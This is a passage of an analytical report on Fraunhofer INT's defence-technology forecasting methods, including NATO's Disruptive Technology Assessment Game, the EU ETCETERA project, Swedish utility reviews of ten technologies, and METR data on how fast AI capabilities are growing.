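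The analyst also has to judge how much of the work civilian companies will do. Defence planners call adapting a civilian product "customizing" and call technology that the defence sector has to develop itself "add-on". The supply truck looks like a case for customizing, since civilian developers also want vehicles that obey safety rules. A monitor that checks whether a weapon may fire would probably need military research. Grüne warns that tight budgets make it difficult to pursue research that promises neither kind of benefit soon, which puts long-term topics at a disadvantage.

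Meanwhile, the planning specialists examine how the technology figures in the plans of Germany, important European countries, the United States, other major states, the EU and NATO. This can reveal possible partners and the risk of doing nothing. INT can also use it to check its own judgement, though the check is weak if the other countries are all following the same fashion.

The two groups draft the recommendation together, and a conference compares it with the others in the volume. For neurosymbolic AI, the published facts would support funding work on safety monitors for unmanned vehicles and leaving the general problem to civilian laboratories. INT's actual advice is not public.

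Finally, five people edit the text under what Grüne calls a "ten-eyes principle". They check its logic, depth and language and hold it to a strict length limit. To meet that limit, they may be tempted to cut the conditions attached to a forecast. The chapters describe, assess and then conclude, a sequence familiar to soldiers. Margin notes and a classification by capability let officials see quickly whether a topic concerns them.

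### Working back from a future system

In its yearly study of a system that might exist in about 30 years, INT works in the opposite direction, from concept to technology. Analysts look for visionary concepts in the military literature, much of it from American institutions, and identify the technologies each would need. They forecast how mature each technology will be by a chosen year, such as 2040, and combine the forecasts to judge whether the system is feasible. They then describe the system's most likely form and its consequences for equipment, capabilities and threats.

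One of the two studies of this type in 2023 was "AI in unmanned mobile systems". Fraunhofer INT names several lines of research that would help such systems operate on their own, including backup AI models, models that adapt, and learning from continuous streams of data. Another is concept drift, which occurs when the world changes so that what a model learned in training no longer holds, as would happen if an opponent changed tactics. INT has not published its maturity estimates for these technologies or its conclusion about the whole system.

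A system may be unlikely to be ready by a given date even if each technology it needs probably will be. If it needs five technologies, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2040, the chance that all five will be ready is only about 33%. Analysts who combine the most likely outcomes for each technology will therefore be too optimistic about the system, unless engineers can replace a missing technology with something else. Grüne does not say how INT deals with this.

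Michael Lauster, who directed INT until 2025, described a more ambitious exercise than the yearly study in the institute's last annual report. He wanted people to imagine themselves in the future and work out which present decisions would have led to good or bad outcomes. The yearly study, as Grüne describes it, works back only to the necessary technologies.

### One likely path or several

INT tends to concentrate on the most likely path in its yearly studies as well as in its forecasts for single technologies. Grüne recommends technology roadmaps to make the conditions visible. A roadmap shows which advances have to come first and which later steps depend on them, so readers can see what a delay would hold up. It can also show alternative paths, but only if an analyst adds them.

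With scenarios, analysts describe several different futures from the start. German defence planners use a similar word, *Szenar*, to mean almost the opposite, a precisely specified combat setting. Grüne thinks a force prepared for a wide range of futures would have to plan more with scenarios, but says scenarios are difficult to fit into the ministry's planning process. INT's last annual report lists scenario analysis among the institute's methods but does not specify whether the WTV uses it.

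A short WTV analysis has little room for a full set of scenarios, but it could include two. These would help most when a technology has close competitors. In 1974, an analyst could have described one future in which the Aérotrain won and another in which faster trains on ordinary rails made it unnecessary. For neurosymbolic AI, the two scenarios would differ in whether neural networks learn to reason well enough on their own.

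### How long a forecast stays useful

In 2016, INT analysed electronic skin, a type of thin, stretchable electronics that imitates some properties of human skin. It updated the analysis in 2023. By then, according to INT, researchers had demonstrated many new designs, often with several functions. A seven-year gap between analyses may be acceptable for a technology that depends on new materials and manufacturing, but it is far too long for many AI topics.

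METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is the time skilled people need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, and the November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, the interval at which the Bundeswehr Planning Office reviews its trends. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different assumptions changed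 the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

These figures do not apply to every AI topic. Newsroom America also reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful. An unmanned vehicle also needs sensors, engines and field trials, which do not improve as fast as software. INT would therefore need to review automated machine learning much more often than the vehicles that might use it.

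The WTV's schedule leaves little room for this. In 2023 it had eleven new topics and two updates, and at that rate fewer than one topic in five could ever be updated. Reviewing every topic more often would be a lot of work. It would be easier to state in each analysis which result would change the recommendation, and to reopen the topic when that result appears. For neurosymbolic AI, an obvious choice is a system that is good at both learning and reasoning. Neural networks have improved so much at mathematics and programming since 2023 that INT already has good reason to reopen the topic.

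## Testing the judgements with soldiers and outside readers

INT's staff judge a technology's military value mostly by reading and discussion. INT helped develop the Disruptive Technology Assessment Game (DTAG), a NATO tabletop game, to test such judgements with people who might have to use the equipment or fight against it. In the game, soldiers try out imagined future systems in a fictional conflict.

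The word "disruptive" comes from business studies, where it describes a technology that overturns a market. Grüne gives the example of digital photography, which was far inferior to film at first. Defence planners borrowed the term for technologies that change military operations so much that long-term plans have to change too. They have not agreed on how fast this must happen. A 2006 definition allows "one or two generations", while a 2011 definition requires a "short time".

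Some NATO members felt that their national foresight programmes gave too little attention to what new technologies would do in the field. In 2006 the NATO research group SAS-062 began work on a method that would bring scientists and experienced soldiers together. Its successor, SAS-082, applied the method from 2009. INT was closely involved in both groups.

### From energy harvesting to a sensor network

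The process starts with each country's own monitoring. National teams pick out technologies that could matter to defence from about 2020 onwards and may describe them on standard "technology cards". Germany's contribution included results from the WTV.

The participants then turn technologies into systems, because soldiers cannot easily judge a technology by itself. Energy harvesting, for example, converts light, heat, movement or other energy in the surroundings into electricity. Grüne thinks it would be pointless to ask a soldier how energy harvesting will affect the protection of convoys. But energy harvesting could power a network of ground sensors, spread over a wide area, that need no maintenance and keep watch indefinitely, and a soldier can say a good deal about such a network. The network therefore goes on an idea-of-system card. The first page describes it briefly for the players,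 and two more pages cover the underlying technologies, expected performance and operational benefits.

A game lasts a week and usually covers four military operations. Soldiers with operational experience form a blue team for their own side and a red team for the opponent. Technology experts take part to prevent unrealistic technical conclusions. Representatives of the Red Cross and other organisations joined some games to make the constraints more realistic, and students joined to add imagination. The games produce descriptions and opinions rather than figures. A full war game would produce figures through computer simulation, but it would need exact specifications, which nobody can give for a system that is still decades away.

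The teams play each operation twice, first with present-day equipment only and then with the systems on the cards. Comparing the two rounds shows what the new systems change. Suppose the blue team has to keep a supply road open. In the first round it might send out regular patrols. In the second it could scatter sensors along the road and hold its patrols back until a sensor detects movement. The red team might then jam the sensors' radio links, or set off so many false alarms that the blue team stops trusting the sensors. Analysts later review the records of several games, including the countermeasures and the players' suggested improvements, and write recommendations for research planners.

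Players know the operation better in the second round, so they might improve even without the cards. The organisers could measure this by having some teams play both rounds with present-day equipment, but Grüne mentions no such comparison.

Another limit, which matters more for judging INT's forecasts, is that the game tests a system's relevance but not its maturity. Players have to assume that the system on each card works. They may discover that a sensor network is easy to defeat, but not whether engineers will have it ready by 2035.

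Grüne, whose institute helped to design the DTAG, describes it as a cost-effective way to advise decision-makers on what to invest in, but gives no cost figures. Grüne also warns in the same chapter that preparing and evaluating a game takes considerable effort. A more concrete benefit is that players came up with their own systems, which the technology experts worked into new cards for later games.

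### Canadian and Nordic versions

Canada's defence research agency adapted the game. *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part I Report and Analysis* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) describes the first part, which 24 scientists and officers played in Ottawa over two days in October 2010. Two teams of scientists, each with a military adviser, invented systems for missions in a scenario set in the Horn of Africa, such as fighting piracy and recovering a kidnapped VIP. A red team of officers then looked for ways to defeat those systems. The scientists' teams produced 18 cards, the red team 13 and individual participants 16, for a total of 47.

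The confrontation exposed weaknesses in the cards, but it also tempted the teams to try to win. The organisers therefore proposed adding a joint session in which both sides would improve the cards. In the second part, planned for early 2011, teams would plan a mission, receive the cards and plan again. The organisers would judge how disruptive a card was by the difference between the two plans. This measures how much a system changes a plan, which may differ from how much it improves the outcome. In a later article, Adlakha-Hutcheon still listed the DTAG among the tools that NATO's science organisation uses.

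The Nordic countries connected their games more closely to defence planning. Andås, Damsgaard and colleagues (2016), in *Emerging technology concepts and defence planning in the Nordic countries*, analysed a series of "NordTech Games" and selected the 11 idea-of-system cards with the highest overall impact. They then assessed what each system could mean for the Nordic countries' planning, including its effects on military operations and organisations. The cards' use by several countries besides Germany is some evidence that the format is useful, but it doesn't show whether the systems on them will ever exist.

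### Three searches and five shared results

INT also helped adapt the game for civilian security in ETCETERA, an EU project that ran from October 2011 to November 2013. Three of the project's partners independently looked for emerging technologies that could matter to European security between 2020 and 2030. INT drew on its experience with the WTV and other forecasts, the Spanish consultancy Isdefe used a core team of experts supported by outside researchers, and the Austrian Institute of Technology used bibliometrics.

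Together the partners found 127 technologies, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project's closing account on the EU's research portal. Only five turned up in more than one search. The partners had expected more overlap and called the result "rather surprising". If each search had caught most of the important technologies, the same ones should have kept appearing. The WTV's topics come from a single team, and the small overlap suggests that another competent team would have given the ministry a very different list. It does not show that INT missed anything vital, since the field is enormous and the partners may have divided it up differently.

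The project then judged 94 of the 127 technologies to be valid, meaning potentially relevant to security and likely to be in use between 2020 and 2030. About 80% of the technologies that experts found passed, compared with about 30% of those found through bibliometrics. This weakly supports INT's preference for relying on its own scientists, because the judgements of validity were also expert opinion, made years before anyone could check them. The partners also concluded that maturity seems harder to judge than relevance, but the method's games test only relevance.

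The adapted game took place once in the Netherlands and once in Spain, with 14 cards based on 16 of the technologies. Two teams of people from the security services and similar organisations moved around a board showing emergencies, explaining how their cards could help and comparing ideas. Neither team played against an opponent, so nobody had the job of defeating the new systems.

When the players voted, they had fairly clear favourites, mostly systems that would improve communications, protect emergency workers or help gather intelligence. The cards they had used during play showed no similar pattern. The Dutch and Spanish groups also differed greatly in how many cards they used per scenario, perhaps because the task forms had changed between the games. The partners still recommended the game as a basis for future ones, but said that making the cards had taken great effort. They called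 the project's results on particular technologies "somewhat arbitrary" and thought it too far-fetched to derive a research agenda from them.

One of those results contains a factual error. INT wrote the project's detailed study of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting them. According to the final report, it was unclear even in theory whether a version that could handle every kind of computation was possible, but the cryptographer Craig Gentry had published such a scheme in 2009. His scheme was far too slow for practical use, so the report's doubts about a commercial product were reasonable. INT's in-house scientists are supposed to prevent this kind of error, though it may have been introduced when someone summarised INT's study.

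### Ten reports reviewed in Sweden

The most detailed outside reading of INT's work comes from Sweden. The country's procurement agency, FMV, asked military technology staff at the Swedish National Defence College to assess, from ten Fraunhofer forecast reports, how useful each of ten technologies would be to the Swedish armed forces between 2025 and 2030.

For the Swedish National Defence College's *Technology Forecast 2012* (2012), the reviewers first summarised each report. They then placed the technology in one or more military scenarios chosen to show its possibilities and drawbacks, and listed its strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats (a SWOT analysis). From this they estimated what the technology would contribute to Swedish capabilities and what it would cost, including training, facilities, research, changes in doctrine and the extra burden on command and supply, as well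 as the purchase price. They defined military utility as achieving the mission efficiently and with the least loss of life and materiel.

| Technology | Utility | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality | Significant | Helps command and intelligence; already proven in head-up displays |
| Nano air vehicles (tiny drones) | Significant | Good for reconnaissance; civilian demand keeps costs down |
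| Solid-state laser weapons | Significant | Could protect ships, with a falling cost per shot |
| Metamaterial cloaking | Uncertain | Might hide submarines from sonar but make them less manoeuvrable |
| Electromagnetic guns | Uncertain | Unsolved problems with power supply and materials |
| Small satellites | Uncertain | Worldwide surveillance, but other means seemed cheaper |
| Ultraviolet communication | Uncertain | Could supplement radio, but poorly understood |
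| Fish-like underwater drones | Negligible | Existing technologies cheaper and simpler |
| Automated behaviour analysis | Negligible | Mainly civilian uses |
| Evolutionary robotics | Negligible | A broad field with very mixed prospects |

In its last rating, the review lists evolutionary robotics under negligible potential, but its explanation describes the potential as uncertain, with a positive effect expected on a broad range of capabilities. If the explanation is right, five technologies belong in the uncertain group and only two in the negligible one.

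The reviewers rated the usefulness of the technologies, not INT's forecasting, so a low rating does not mean that INT's report was poor. For instance, the Swedish reviewers rated the potential of automated behaviour analysis as negligible, but it was among the highest priorities in ETCETERA. The two results are compatible because ETCETERA dealt with civilian security and the Swedes also expected the main uses to be civilian.

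They criticised their own method, warning that participants' assumptions and experience in their own research fields could bias the ratings and that their definition of utility clearly affected the results. They also noted that they had assessed each technology only in the scenarios they chose, which did not cover every use. They most liked that the method was simple and cheap and that it taught the working group something.

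### The Swedish ratings in 2026

The period the reviewers were asked about has now begun, so it is possible to see how some of the ratings are holding up.

The reviewers gave the rating "significant" to nano air vehicles, which are small enough to fit in a hand. British soldiers were flying one of these, the Black Hornet, in Afghanistan by 2013. Small drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, but this is weak evidence for the rating, because most of the drones that have changed the fighting there are larger, and many are adapted civilian models. The reviewers were right that civilian demand would make small drones cheap. They expected the main use to be intelligence, but in Ukraine small drones have also become one of the main weapons.

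Laser weapons have made slower progress. The US Navy put a solid-state laser on the USS Ponce in the Persian Gulf in 2014, and Israel's defence ministry delivered the first Iron Beam air defence laser to its forces at the end of 2025. These weapons have reached armed forces in time, but there are still few of them, so it is too early to call the rating right or wrong.

The answer "uncertain" now looks too cautious for small satellites. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity bought Ukraine's armed forces the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE, whose satellites weigh only around 100 kg. Radar works at night and through cloud, so the satellite could observe Russian positions without risking a pilot. The Swedish reviewers had already noted that satellites can watch distant areas without endangering personnel or violating another state's territory. But the cost put them off, and they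 had doubts about mass-produced nanosatellites, which are much smaller than ICEYE's. They also expected to know considerably more within five years, so "uncertain" was a fair answer in 2012.

These comparisons test the Swedish ratings and, to some extent, the choice of topics, but not INT's forecasts, because the ratings do not show when INT expected each technology to mature. All three technologies deserved a report in 2012, which is to INT's credit, though many other people were also following them.

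Drones also show that a correct early assessment may achieve little. Weber and Bresinsky, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, their introduction to a 2026 journal issue on future warfare, write that drones and other recent developments took politicians and other decision-makers partly by surprise. They are not writing about Sweden in particular. But FMV had a favourable assessment of very small drones fourteen years ago, and INT's report before that, so a lack of early warning cannot fully explain the surprise.

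### Later Swedish methods

Swedish researchers have since worked on the weaknesses the 2012 reviewers identified. *Military utility* (Andersson, Bang and colleagues, 2015) defines the concept more fully, as a combination of a system's military effectiveness, its suitability for the rest of the force and its affordability, always for a particular user in a particular situation. A laser that destroys every target would still score badly on suitability if the navy's ships could not supply enough power for it.

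The college, now the Swedish Defence University, has continued to assess documents about future technologies. Its 2022 project description, *Assessment of military value*, lists FMV among the partners and adds ethical implications to the questions for each technology. It does not identify who wrote the documents, so Fraunhofer's part in this later work is unclear.

The most recent change concerns the people who make the assessments. Dansarie, Andersson and Silfverskiöld (2025), in *Crowd Assessment of the Military Utility of Future Technologies*, built a web application in which experts contribute anonymously and at different times. A junior officer can disagree with a professor without either knowing who the other is, and many more people can take part than in a seminar. This could reduce the bias that worried the 2012 reviewers, provided the participants come from different backgrounds.

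Dansarie and colleagues showed that the application can support such assessments while keeping participants anonymous, but not yet that the assessments are better. The application still needs to be easier to use, and they recommend trying it on real future technologies with large, varied groups of experts and students.

### Accuracy and influence

None of these games and reviews measured how many of INT's forecasts came true. This can be done even for distant forecasts. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed the accuracy of predictions made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems. INT or the ministry could do the same with the WTV, whose early quarterly issues are now about fifteen years old. Even a 2011 forecast for the "short to medium term" should have come true by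 now.

INT's influence is harder to measure than its accuracy, and Grüne concedes that the institute can rarely demonstrate it. Grüne mentions individual cases in which INT's work directly affected decisions, and maintains that decades of work have proved the value of its early warnings, but describes no case in which a warning changed what the ministry did.

The chapter also recommends continuous dialogue with the client during long projects, because people involved from the beginning tend to stand behind the result. This is sensible advice for getting a report read, but it also means that the ministry's satisfaction with the WTV is weak evidence of its accuracy, since the officials who praise a forecast may have helped to shape it.
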